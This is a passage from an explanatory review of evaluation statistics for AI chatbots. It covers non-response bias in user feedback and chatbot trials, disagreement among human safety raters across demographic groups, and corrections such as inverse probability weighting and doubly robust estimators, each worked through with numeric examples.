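Weighting corrects for the over-representation of topics that attract many votes, but not of dissatisfied users within a topic, so the weighted estimate is still 25 points too low. The last model adds two priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can revise. It assumes that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to vote. This model's interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but it was typically 40 points wide.

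The first prior fits the simulation suspiciously well. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%. An operator who knew that average would hardly need a model, because about 4.4% of all answers received a positive vote (26.2% of 16.7%), and dividing that by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the right answer. An operator who believed that 5% of satisfied users vote would get 87%, and one who believed 10% would get 44%.

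Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can take these priors from a dashboard, without any true labels. But a dashboard shows the share of all conversations that get a positive vote, which is the system's quality multiplied by the response rate of satisfied users. To separate the two, they suggest assuming a quality of about 50%. If 5% of conversations get a positive vote, the operator would infer that 10% of satisfied users vote. Dividing 5% by 10% then gives back the assumed quality of 50%, however good or bad the system is. They deny that this is circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but they do not provide the information needed to separate quality from response rate.

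They also varied how strongly dissatisfaction increased the chance of a vote, which is the response ratio if an unsatisfactory answer counts as harm. Each error below is the distance, in percentage points, from the true quality.

| Highest possible response ratio | Answers with a vote | Error of raw votes | Error after weighting | Error of informed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
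| 3 | 9.8% | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 22.4% | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When dissatisfaction had no effect on voting, the informed model did worse than the raw votes because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. It did much better in the other three rows. However, the simulator drew each topic's ratio between 1 and the maximum on a logarithmic scale, so the typical ratio in the last row is only about 5.5, and the sweep stays fairly close to the model's assumed ratio of 2.5.

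A company could not tell from the votes alone which model to trust. Morandi and Viswanathan compared how well the models predicted data left out of the fitting. The informed model predicted only slightly better than a simple one that assumes satisfied and dissatisfied users vote equally often, yet the simple model's estimate of quality was off by 26 points.

Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to real users. It treats GPT-4's scores as the truth, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that AI judges have known biases, such as a preference for answers of certain lengths. Those biases matter little for checking whether a method can recover a hidden number. The larger problem is that every simulated user recognised a bad answer and voted accordingly, which real users may not do.

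To show that the problem is large in practice, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system where feedback put quality at 34% and the "recovered" true quality was 83%. The figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a technical disclosure by Gupta and Morandi (2025). The word "recovered" suggests that 83% is a corrected estimate, not an independent measurement. By the odds formula, a gap that large would require dissatisfied users to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, well above the range of 1.5 to 6 that Morandi and Viswanathan consider typical.

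They divide conversations by topic, not by the user's sex, race or age, so any application to demographic groups is an inference. Under the odds formula, an operator who assumes the same response ratio for women and men divides both groups' odds of an unsatisfactory answer by the same number, which leaves the odds ratio between them as biased as before. Relying on the rate of positive votes can also mislead. Suppose 80% of answers are satisfactory in both groups, but 7% of satisfied users vote in one group and 3.5% in the other. An operator who assumes 7% for both would estimate that 80% of answers are satisfactory in the first group and 40% in the second.

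### Whether silence means satisfaction

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. This does not fit the common belief, reflected in Morandi and Viswanathan's priors, that people mostly respond when something has gone wrong.

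Dissatisfied users could still be over-represented among those votes. If they were 2.5 times as likely to vote as satisfied users, 91% of all interactions would have been satisfactory. If they were half as likely to vote as satisfied users, the figure would be only 66%. Choosing between these figures requires information about the people who didn't vote.

In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) tried to estimate how satisfied a consumer-goods company's customers were, including those who left no rating. Their firm, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis. They had GPT-4.1 predict satisfaction from the text of 8,880 support conversations, only 537 of which customers had rated. The average prediction was 3.62 out of 5 for customers who had given a rating and 2.91 for those who hadn't, so at this company the customers who gave no rating seem to have been less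 satisfied.

Some of that difference may be prediction error, because Hong and Potteiger could check the model's predictions only where customers had given ratings. In one set of rated chats, the predictions were right on average but wrong by at least two points in 83 cases. The most common of these large errors, with 29 cases, was a low predicted score when the customer was happy with how the company had handled the request, even though the problem remained unsolved. If unrated conversations ended that way more often than rated ones, the model would have exaggerated the dissatisfaction of customers who gave no rating. The 8,880 conversations include both automated chats and phone calls, and most of the ratings came from chats, so the comparison partly reflects differences between chats and calls.

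Hong and Potteiger also found errors in the opposite direction. In 23 of the 83 cases, the model gave a high score to a fluent, polite conversation in which the assistant hadn't done what the customer wanted. Customers' own ratings could be unreliable too. One customer called the assistant "very helpful" but gave it the lowest score, explaining that they "wanted to press something".

### Harm that users do not report

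Users can report only the harm they notice. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to flag Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of three harms: people forming false beliefs, handing over moral judgements to the AI, or handing over personal decisions to it. For each kind of potential harm, users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of positive votes than they gave conversations in general.

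Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. It was well below average when they had acted on its advice in ways that were untrue to themselves. The classifier usually identified these cases from expressions of regret. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations lower when they recognise the harm, and may rate them higher when they don't.

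For some of these harms, a negative vote is a worse-than-chance label. Suppose users vote against 15% of harmful conversations and 20% of harmless ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a measure used for clinical tests, is then −0.05, where chance would give 0. A group with more harmful conversations will therefore have slightly fewer negative votes, and collecting a vote on every conversation would not correct this. However, the classifier made mistakes, and most flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm. The figures also describe only people who chose to vote, who may differ from those who did not.

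Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were flagged rose over the year. They could not tell whether Claude's conversations had become riskier or different people had started rating them. For example, if better models made fewer simple coding errors, fewer people would leave ratings to complain about code, and personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Comparing two months can go wrong for the same reasons as comparing two groups of people.

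Trials of mental health chatbots also often depend on participants to report harm. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no treatment. Participants reported no adverse events, but 55 of the 147 did not complete the final questionnaire. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a Hong Kong trial of chatbots with scripted replies, encouraged participants to report any discomfort. Nobody reported a serious adverse event, but the researchers didn't ask participants who left the trial why they left.

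Researchers can review conversations directly instead of relying on user reports. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of a generative version of the therapy chatbot Woebot. After the trial, researchers reviewed all the AI-written text and found no failures of the predefined guardrails. Such a review provides complete labels for that kind of failure in every group in the trial, but it does not show how users felt after they closed the app.

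### Who leaves chatbot trials

Self-reported outcomes go missing in hospitals too, and Grzenda and Widge call for psychiatric records to include far more of them. Trials collect self-reports deliberately but still lose many participants. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 60% to 65% of each arm answered the final questionnaire after three weeks. Elsewhere in the paper, they count 76 of the 147 participants as dropouts, which doesn't match those rates.

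Older participants were less likely to answer, with the odds falling by about 5% per year of age. If 70% of 30-year-olds answered, about 46% of 50-year-olds would have. People who were more positive about AI at the start were more likely to answer. If they also judge a chatbot's help more kindly, the final questionnaires would make the chatbot look more helpful than it was.

This unequal coverage would bias a comparison between older and younger users if, for instance, older people left because the chatbot wasn't helping and younger people left because they were busy. Kuta and colleagues also tested whether the data were missing completely at random and could not reject that hypothesis (P = 0.06). But no such test can rule out that people left because of how they felt at the end, and age had already predicted who stayed.

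In the Hong Kong trial, 38 of 140 people in the chatbot group missed the last questionnaire, compared with 13 of 145 on the waiting list. Those who left had started with worse depression, averaging 9.6 on a 27-point scale, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. Leaving them out lowers the group's average starting score from 7.5 to 7.0, so comparing everyone at the start with those remaining at the end would show an improvement even if nobody had changed. The researchers used a model that could account for starting scores, but they had no record of whether people had got worse just before leaving.

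In a Japanese trial of online therapy for depression, little more than a third of participants in the two therapy arms met the criteria for adherence. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, which reports the trial, links low adherence to being male, older and employed, and warns that data may be missing not at random because participants' characteristics influenced who left. But sex, age and employment were recorded, so the greater worry is that people who weren't improving were more likely to leave than otherwise similar people.

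Missing data isn't always related to age. *Perceived support from AI health tools and exercise adherence among university students* retained 438 of 684 students for analysis after three rounds of questionnaires, and those lost did not differ in age from those kept. But almost everyone was about 21, so the survey provides little evidence about older users.

### Answering differently

A low rate of reported harm can come from missing labels or from wrong ones, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a chatbot harms 20 of 100 people in each of two groups. Everyone in group 1 answers a questionnaire accurately, so the reported rate is 20%. In group 2, 10 of the people harmed don't answer, so the reported rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. Contacting those 10 people would recover the true rate. If instead everyone in group 2 answers, but 10 of the people harmed describe the chatbot's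 advice as acceptable, the reported rate is 10%. The auditor would then need some other measure of harm, because there are no nonrespondents to contact.

A survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 illustrates how hard it is to tell whether subgroups had different experiences or differed in who responded. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) contacted 2,125 people, of whom 1,058 responded. About 13% had asked an AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of those had found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Black respondents had much lower odds of calling it helpful than White respondents (odds ratio 0.15, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.65).

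McBain and colleagues suggest that the AI systems may lack cultural competence, in which case they served Black users less well. The difference could also arise if Black users were stricter about what they called helpful, or if satisfied Black users were less likely to answer the survey. For non-response alone to explain an odds ratio of 0.15, the two groups' response ratios would have to differ almost sevenfold, which seems implausible. But a roughly 1.5-fold difference would explain an odds ratio of 0.65, which is also consistent with the data.

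The interval is wide because the sample is small. Only 103 respondents were Black, and if they used AI for such advice at the average rate, about 13 of them rated it. The survey's weights make the sample resemble the population in recorded characteristics, but they cannot correct for satisfaction influencing who answers.

By contrast, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) reports no significant association between any of four user ratings of a depression-screening chatbot and users' age, gender, ethnicity or education. This is some evidence against large differences in how groups use rating scales, at least for that chatbot. It does not rule them out, because a group that was treated worse but rated more generously could have the same average score as other groups.

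### What is known about demographic groups

There is direct evidence that some groups are more likely than others to leave chatbot studies, and McBain and colleagues provide direct evidence of a racial difference in how people rate AI advice. But no one appears to have published how response ratios differ by sex, race or age for votes and complaints on chatbots in everyday use. Sharma and colleagues do not break down Claude's votes by demographic group, and Hong and Potteiger compare only customers who gave ratings with those who didn't. To measure these differences, researchers would need to know each user's group and the true outcomes of conversations that got no vote.

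*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, raises a closely related problem, cautioning that "not all types of users give feedback at the same rate". It suggests, for example, that people who do some kinds of work might be more critical than others. The researchers also used an AI judge to assess whether each task was completed. Their caution is reasonable, but it doesn't include a measurement of how much users differ.

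Public complaints are also hard to interpret. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum as an approximation of user feedback. It cites earlier research showing that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, White and educated, so complaints on the forum probably over-represent the problems those users have. These demographics don't show whether a young man harmed by ChatGPT is more likely to post than an older woman harmed in the same way, or how often either would post after a good experience.

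Lacking such data, researchers have begun to simulate it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) starts with 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which independent annotators had rated for satisfaction. It then uses a language model to simulate customers from 2,000 descriptions of people and predict whether each would leave a rating. This is useful for testing a correction when both satisfaction and personality affect who responds. But the response rates are based on the model's predictions of how people behave, so they cannot show whether real customers of different genders or ages respond differently to the same bad answer.

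## Human safety ratings of AI conversations

Instead of relying on feedback that users volunteer, evaluators can pay people to rate a fixed set of conversations. This lets them decide in advance which conversations get a label and who supplies it. It can eliminate missing labels, but raters may still disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### Every conversation to every rater

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of safety ratings that initially had no gaps. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations, producing 43,050 overall ratings. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harmful content and unfair bias, and a single "yes" meant the reply was rated unsafe. Raters could not choose which replies to rate, so a reply's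 severity did not affect whether it got a label.

The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. The counts before and after show that it removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team looked for raters who kept giving the same answer, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with other raters unusually often, and then inspected the suspicious cases by hand. Raters might disagree with everyone else because they were careless or because they noticed harms that most people missed. If the team removed any careful raters who had noticed such harms, whether a rating is missing depends on the rating itself, and the data are MNAR again.

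Researchers typically use three to five raters per item, according to an AIhub report on a talk by Aroyo. With 123 raters, about 20% of the conversations had no clear majority, but with fewer than 20 raters the share was around 40% or more.

Human checks can cover little data in each language. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people check each sampled item but sampled only 20 chatbot responses per language. If the raters' majority verdict matched the benchmark's label for 16 of those 20, the true rate of agreement could lie between about 58% and 92%. *IndicSafe* (2026) had people review 5% of its data. Their agreement with an AI judge ranged from 0.60 for Punjabi to 0.69 for Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

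Other evaluations label only certain kinds of cases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for example, checked volunteers' conversations only when their AI judge had rated them high-risk.

### Different thresholds for harm

Raters from different groups may disagree even when every rater judges every conversation. In one conversation that Homan and colleagues discuss, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With so few raters, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. If these percentages are right, taking a majority vote would widen the gap. A majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call the reply unsafe 78% of the time, compared with 30% for three White raters.

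Differences between groups of raters may not show up in averages. Homan and colleagues modelled 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations and found no clear overall difference between most racial groups. But they estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

Differences between raters are most likely to bias a comparison between groups of users when different people rate each group's conversations, as usually happens when the groups speak different languages. Suppose that in each of two languages, 10% of a chatbot's replies are moderately harmful and 15% are severely harmful. If raters in the first language call both kinds unsafe, while raters in the second call only severe harm unsafe, the measured harm rates are 25% and 15%, even though no labels are missing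 and the chatbot is equally safe in both languages. The gap would disappear if bilingual raters judged both sets by the same standard.

This difficulty arose in *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering eight languages and six Asian countries. Three local raters judged each response, and India had only four raters for each language. Agreement among Korean raters was above 0.9 for English prompts but about 0.5 for Korean ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, a contractor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the paper's co-authors, mostly graduate students, rated the Korean ones. The lower agreement could therefore come from the language or from the raters. Having both panels rate some of the same conversations would help to separate the two.

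Raters can also use the same scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated images that people scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They assumed that each item has an underlying severity, that raters perceive it differently, and that higher perceived severity makes a higher score more likely. They then measured two things against a reference label of harmful or harmless.

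The first measure asks whether each step up the scale means more harm. Let P(s) be the share of items with score s that the reference calls harmful. For each score s, the measure adds up

P(s) − (the highest P at any score from 0 to i)

over every lower score i. It then sums the results for all scores and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. If P rises from 10% through 20%, 40% and 60% to 80%, the result is 0.60. If P is 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, the result is 0.47, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing.

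The second measure is a version of the AUC (the chance that a harmful item gets a higher score than a harmless one) that counts ties as failures. Because it depends only on ranking, it would not change if a rater scored everything one point too high, although that could greatly change the measured harm rate.

When trained experts' labels were the reference, Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. When the other raters' judgements were the reference, Black raters did worst on both. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss severity that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines may cover it better. A low result therefore shows that a group disagrees with a particular reference, not necessarily that it rates badly. Mishra and colleagues also warn against using the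 measures to exclude groups. The study used images and a second data set of online comments, so its results may not carry over to chatbot conversations.

### Working out each rater's rules

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind disagreements in DICES. They had a language model mark which features each conversation contained, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. They then used software to find, for each rater, a short list of feature combinations that predicted an "unsafe" rating. Comparing each list with one learned from the experts' labels showed which rules the rater seemed to apply but the experts did not.

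Researchers tested the method on AI raters, whose rules they could control. When they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the inferred rules reflected the difference. For five AI raters without such instructions, the inferred rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels.

Among the human raters, they found three patterns:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply.
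- Some considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a mistake and the other two as signs that the policy was unclear. Such a mistake could bias a subgroup score even if the same people rate everyone's conversations. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe in each of two groups, and a quarter of raters also mark safe replies as unsafe whenever the user mentions something harmful. If users do so in 20% of the safe conversations in the first group and 40% in the second, an average of 14.5% of ratings in the first group and 19% in the second will be "unsafe". Clearer instructions could remove this gap, but adding raters with the same misunderstanding would not.

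The method also suggested differences in values. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a user's claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject. University-educated raters called it unsafe when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while less educated raters called it safe. These examples are only suggestive, since a rule that distinguishes two groups may be based on very few of the 350 conversations. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed as unreliable, so some of the mistakes may come from them.

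### Error or disagreement

DICES also has safety labels from experts at Google, who disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters about 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a safety problem in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such differences.

One approach treats the expert label, or a written definition, as correct. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI raters who applied detailed definitions of harm. It examines 91 cases where the human majority disagreed with the AI majority, and attributes many of them to human mistakes. For example, raters who thought a conversation fitted best under "financial harm" clearly failed to follow instructions when they didn't also mark it as "non-violent crime", since it could belong to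 both categories.

If the experts called half of the DICES conversations unsafe, this approach gives the crowd's majority vote a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 92%. Out of every 100 conversations, the vote would have flagged 20 of the 50 unsafe ones and 4 of the 50 safe ones, putting the harm rate at 24% instead of 50%.

Aroyo and colleagues take the other approach, which also uses the word "bias" differently. They deliberately avoid applying it to differences between raters, which they describe as diversity because people's experiences shape what they consider harmful. On this view, contested harms have no single true label, and anyone reporting a score should state whose judgement it represents.

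| | One correct label | Several legitimate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What a subgroup score estimates | Share of the group's conversations that break the policy | Share that a stated population would call unsafe |
| A rater disagrees with the expert | The rater has made an error | The rater may have a different standard |
| What "bias" means | Labels differ systematically from the correct ones | The raters don't represent the stated population, or they misread the task |

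The second approach reintroduces missing data, because the opinions of people who never became raters are unobserved. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) treats this as a survey problem and recommends weighting raters to match the population. The choice of population can reverse the majority verdict. In the lynching example, 53% of raters would call the reply unsafe in an equal mix of Black and White raters, but 43% would with four White raters for every Black rater.

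Neither approach works for every question. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a vote of a hundred people, except when the vote is close. Much of the 34% disagreement in DICES is therefore probably systematic, but that does not show who is right. The experts who write company policy can settle the questions about it among the 16, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a brand. They have less authority over whether a reply demeans someone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from carelessness or poor task design.

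Asking raters narrower questions can help. Parrish and colleagues have raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, because a response can be safe but culturally inappropriate. For example, a chatbot that recommends a clock as a gift puts nobody in danger, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. For contested harms, an auditor can similarly report both the experts' harm rate and the rate according to raters from the affected group.

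### When only approved outputs have labels

Sometimes reviewers record only the outputs they approve. A harmful output then never gets a label, so the response ratio is zero and the harm rate among labelled outputs is 0% in every group. Statisticians call this positive and unlabelled data. "Positive" here means good, and the unlabelled outputs include both good and bad ones.

The arithmetic is the same as for users' positive votes. If e is the chance that a good output receives an approval, then

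harm rate = 1 − (share approved / e)

Suppose reviewers approve 30% of outputs in group 1 and 20% in group 2. If they approve 40% of good outputs in both groups, the harm rates are 25% and 50%. If they approve 40% of good outputs in group 1 but 25% in group 2, the harm rates are 25% and 20%, so group 1 has the higher rate. We cannot tell from the approvals alone which case is true.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI judges that choose the better of two answers. A positive is a choice a human has confirmed. The method represents each choice as a list of numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. It matches a fixed fraction of the unlabelled choices to the confirmed ones they most resemble, and reverses choices that match poorly.

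The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the confirmed choices resemble all correct choices, but Zhang and colleagues note that reviewers tend to concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs. If reviewers mostly confirm answers in standard English, the method could reverse correct choices in conversations where people use a dialect.

The second assumption concerns the fraction of unlabelled choices that are correct. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by checking how often the judge agreed with humans in a sample where every human preference was known. Someone with only approvals would not have such a sample. Zhang and colleagues list a better way of estimating the fraction as future work.

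The results are also less impressive than they first appear. Mistral, a small open model, agreed with humans more often on all six question types. Its largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing all its original choices would have produced 62.4%, excluding ties. For Qwen, another small model, the changes in agreement ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

### An audit of insurance decisions

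Labels for both right and wrong decisions make a more direct audit possible. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their own company's product. American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must agree that a treatment is medically necessary before they will cover it. Anterior's system reads the patient's records and either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer, but never recommends denial.

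The audit covers 7,166 cases that trained nurses also reviewed. An error is any case where the system recommended approval and the nurse did not, or where the system escalated a case the nurse would have approved. Selvaraj and colleagues compare error rates instead of approval rates because medical need can legitimately differ between groups. They decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within that range.

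| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Aged 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and White | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The results for sex and age are precise enough to rule out large differences in how often the system disagreed with nurses on the reviewed cases. But a tolerance of 5 percentage points is wide when the error rate is only about 6%. A group with an error rate of 10.9% would fall within that tolerance of a group at 6%, even though its rate is nearly twice as high.

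A combined error rate can also hide unequal treatment. If 5% of one group's cases were needless escalations and 1% were wrongful approvals, and another group had the reverse, both would have an error rate of 6%. But the first group would face more delays, while the second would more often get approval for treatments that didn't meet the criteria.

The audit uses the nurses' decisions as the reference, so it cannot detect a bias that the nurses and the system share. If both required stronger evidence of pain from women than from men, they would agree, and the error rates for women and men would look equal. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' judgements may be biased, and they limit their conclusions to cases that nurses reviewed. If Anterior's customers sent some kinds of case for review more often than others, the error rates in everyday use could differ from those in the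 audit.

Race had the most missing data. The auditors took it from patients' medical documents and found it for only 920 cases, or 13%. They left the other 6,246 out of the racial comparison. When they adjusted comparisons of other groups for race, they kept those cases and coded their race as "unknown". This preserves the sample size but treats everyone whose race is unknown as a single group, so it cannot fully adjust for racial differences among them.

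The unadjusted interval for race falls just inside the tolerance, but Selvaraj and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. When they adjusted for the insurers' guidelines and one other characteristic at a time, the intervals extended beyond 5 points.

More cases with recorded race would narrow those intervals, but the comparison would still assume that these cases resemble the ones where race is missing. If the error rates were equal where race was recorded but 6 points apart where it wasn't, the overall difference would be about 5.2 points, which is outside the tolerance. The reported interval doesn't account for this possibility because it allows only for chance variation among the 920 cases.

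## Reweighting the labelled cases

In the insurance audit, the racial comparison left out every case without a recorded race. Most subgroup scores also leave out unlabelled cases. An auditor who knows something about those cases can instead use inverse probability weighting, which lets similar labelled cases stand in for them. If reviewers read one in ten conversations of a given kind, each one they read counts as ten.

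### Deriving the weights

Let π(x, a) = P(R = 1 | X = x, A = a) be the chance that a case in group a with covariates x gets a label. The weighted harm rate for the group is

weighted rate = Σ (Rᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (Rᵢ / πᵢ)

where both sums run over the group's cases. The numerator estimates how many cases are harmful and the denominator how many there are. If labels are missing at random (MAR), a harmful case has a chance π of getting a label. It counts 1/π if it gets one and zero if it doesn't, so on average it counts π × 1/π = 1. The same is true of a harmless case.

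The weights also correct accuracy scores. Weighted sensitivity is the total weight of the labelled harmful cases that a classifier flagged, divided by the total weight of all labelled harmful cases. The Begg–Greenes correction is one example. For the biopsy data above, it amounts to a weight of 1.33 for patients with abnormal images and 10 for those with normal ones.

Weighting needs two conditions:

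- **MAR within each group.** Labels must be MAR given the covariates in every group that the auditor compares.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case in every group must have some chance of a label. If reviewers never read severe cases, no labelled case can stand in for them.

An auditor can partly check overlap by looking for kinds of cases with no labels, but can't check MAR this way.

### One example, two results

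Suppose a group has 800 mild cases, of which 10% are harmful, and 200 severe cases, of which 60% are harmful, so the true harm rate is 20%. In the first version of this example, reviewers label half of the mild cases and a tenth of the severe ones. In the second, they label harmless cases at those same rates but harmful cases at half those rates.

| | MAR: mild | MAR: severe | MNAR: mild | MNAR: severe |
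|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 80 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Chance of a label: harmful, harmless | 50%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 25%, 50% | 5%, 10% |
| Harmful labels | 40 of 400 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 380 | 6 of 14 |
| Weight of each label | 2 | 10 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Harmful cases after weighting | 80 | 120 | 42 | 86 |

In the first version, the raw harm rate is 52 out of 420, or 12.4%. Weighting raises it to 200 out of 1,000, which is the true rate of 20%.

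In the second version, the raw rate is 26 out of 394, or 6.6%, and weighting raises it only to 12.8%. Since 380 of the 800 mild cases have labels, the auditor gives each labelled mild case a weight of 800/380, or 2.1. The harmful mild cases needed a weight of 4, because only a quarter of them got a label, but the auditor can't learn this from the data. Another group with a true harm rate of 15% and labels that are MAR would look more dangerous than this one after weighting.

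Weighting still brought the score closer to the truth, because both biases made the group look safer. When the biases point in opposite directions, weighting can make the score worse. Suppose reviewers label 50% of harmful mild cases, 25% of harmless mild cases, 10% of harmful severe cases and 5% of harmless severe cases. The raw rate of harm is 22%, lowered because severe cases are labelled less often than mild ones and raised because harmful cases are labelled more often than harmless ones. Weighting removes only the first bias, so the rate rises to 29.5%. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a study of a method from genetics, found in simulations that weighting with a wrong model of who was selected sometimes produced more bias than not weighting.

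### Post-stratification

The same correction can start from the harm rates instead of the weights. Post-stratification divides a group into strata, calculates the harm rate among the labelled cases in each one, and averages these rates according to the strata's true sizes:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

This gives the same answer as weighting each labelled case by the number of cases in its stratum divided by the number of labelled cases in that stratum. Morandi and Viswanathan used post-stratification when they tested weighting by topic.

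The actual counts are useful even when the auditor chose the labelling rates. Reviewers might aim to label a tenth of the 200 severe cases but label 25 instead of 20, and find that 15 are harmful. The planned weight of 10 would count the 200 severe cases as 250 and give a harm rate of 21.9%. Using the actual count gives a weight of 200/25 = 8 and a harm rate of 20%.

With many covariates, some strata will have no labels, so analysts usually estimate π with a model such as logistic regression. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, note that weighting needs only a model of who has complete data, whereas filling in the missing values needs a model of those values. A poor model of either kind can cause serious bias when much of the data is missing.

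### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of model and is right if either one is. Let m(x) be the predicted harm rate for cases with covariates x. The estimate is the average, over all the group's cases, of

m(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The first term is a prediction for every case. The second uses the labelled cases to correct the predictions, giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to get a label.

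In the first version of the example, suppose the model wrongly predicts a 10% chance of harm for every case. It then predicts 2 harmful cases among the 20 labelled severe cases, but 12 were harmful. The 10 extra cases have a weight of 10 each, so they add 100 harmful cases per 1,000 and raise the estimate from 10% to 20%. Now suppose the predictions are right but the auditor wrongly thinks that every case had a 42% chance of being labelled. The labelled cases match the predictions in both strata, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 20%. If the predictions and the label probabilities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 12.4%, the same as the raw rate.

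In general, if π̂ and m are the two models' estimates, and π and μ are the true chance of a label and the true harm rate, then

bias = average of (π / π̂ − 1) × (μ − m)

The errors multiply, so two models that are each slightly wrong produce a very small bias.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* on two sets of conversations, DICES and PRISM. In each, some raters dropped out, and the rated conversations differed from those whose average rating the researchers wanted to know. Humans rated the DICES conversations for harm from 1 to 4, while GPT-5 simulated ratings of the PRISM conversations for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The prediction model also used an AI judge's guesses at how each rater would respond.

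| Method | DICES: average error | DICES: 95% intervals containing the truth | PRISM: average error | PRISM: 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0.10 | 0% | 1.30 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.17 | 7% | 25.49 | 0% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.05 | 32% | 0.68 | 82% |
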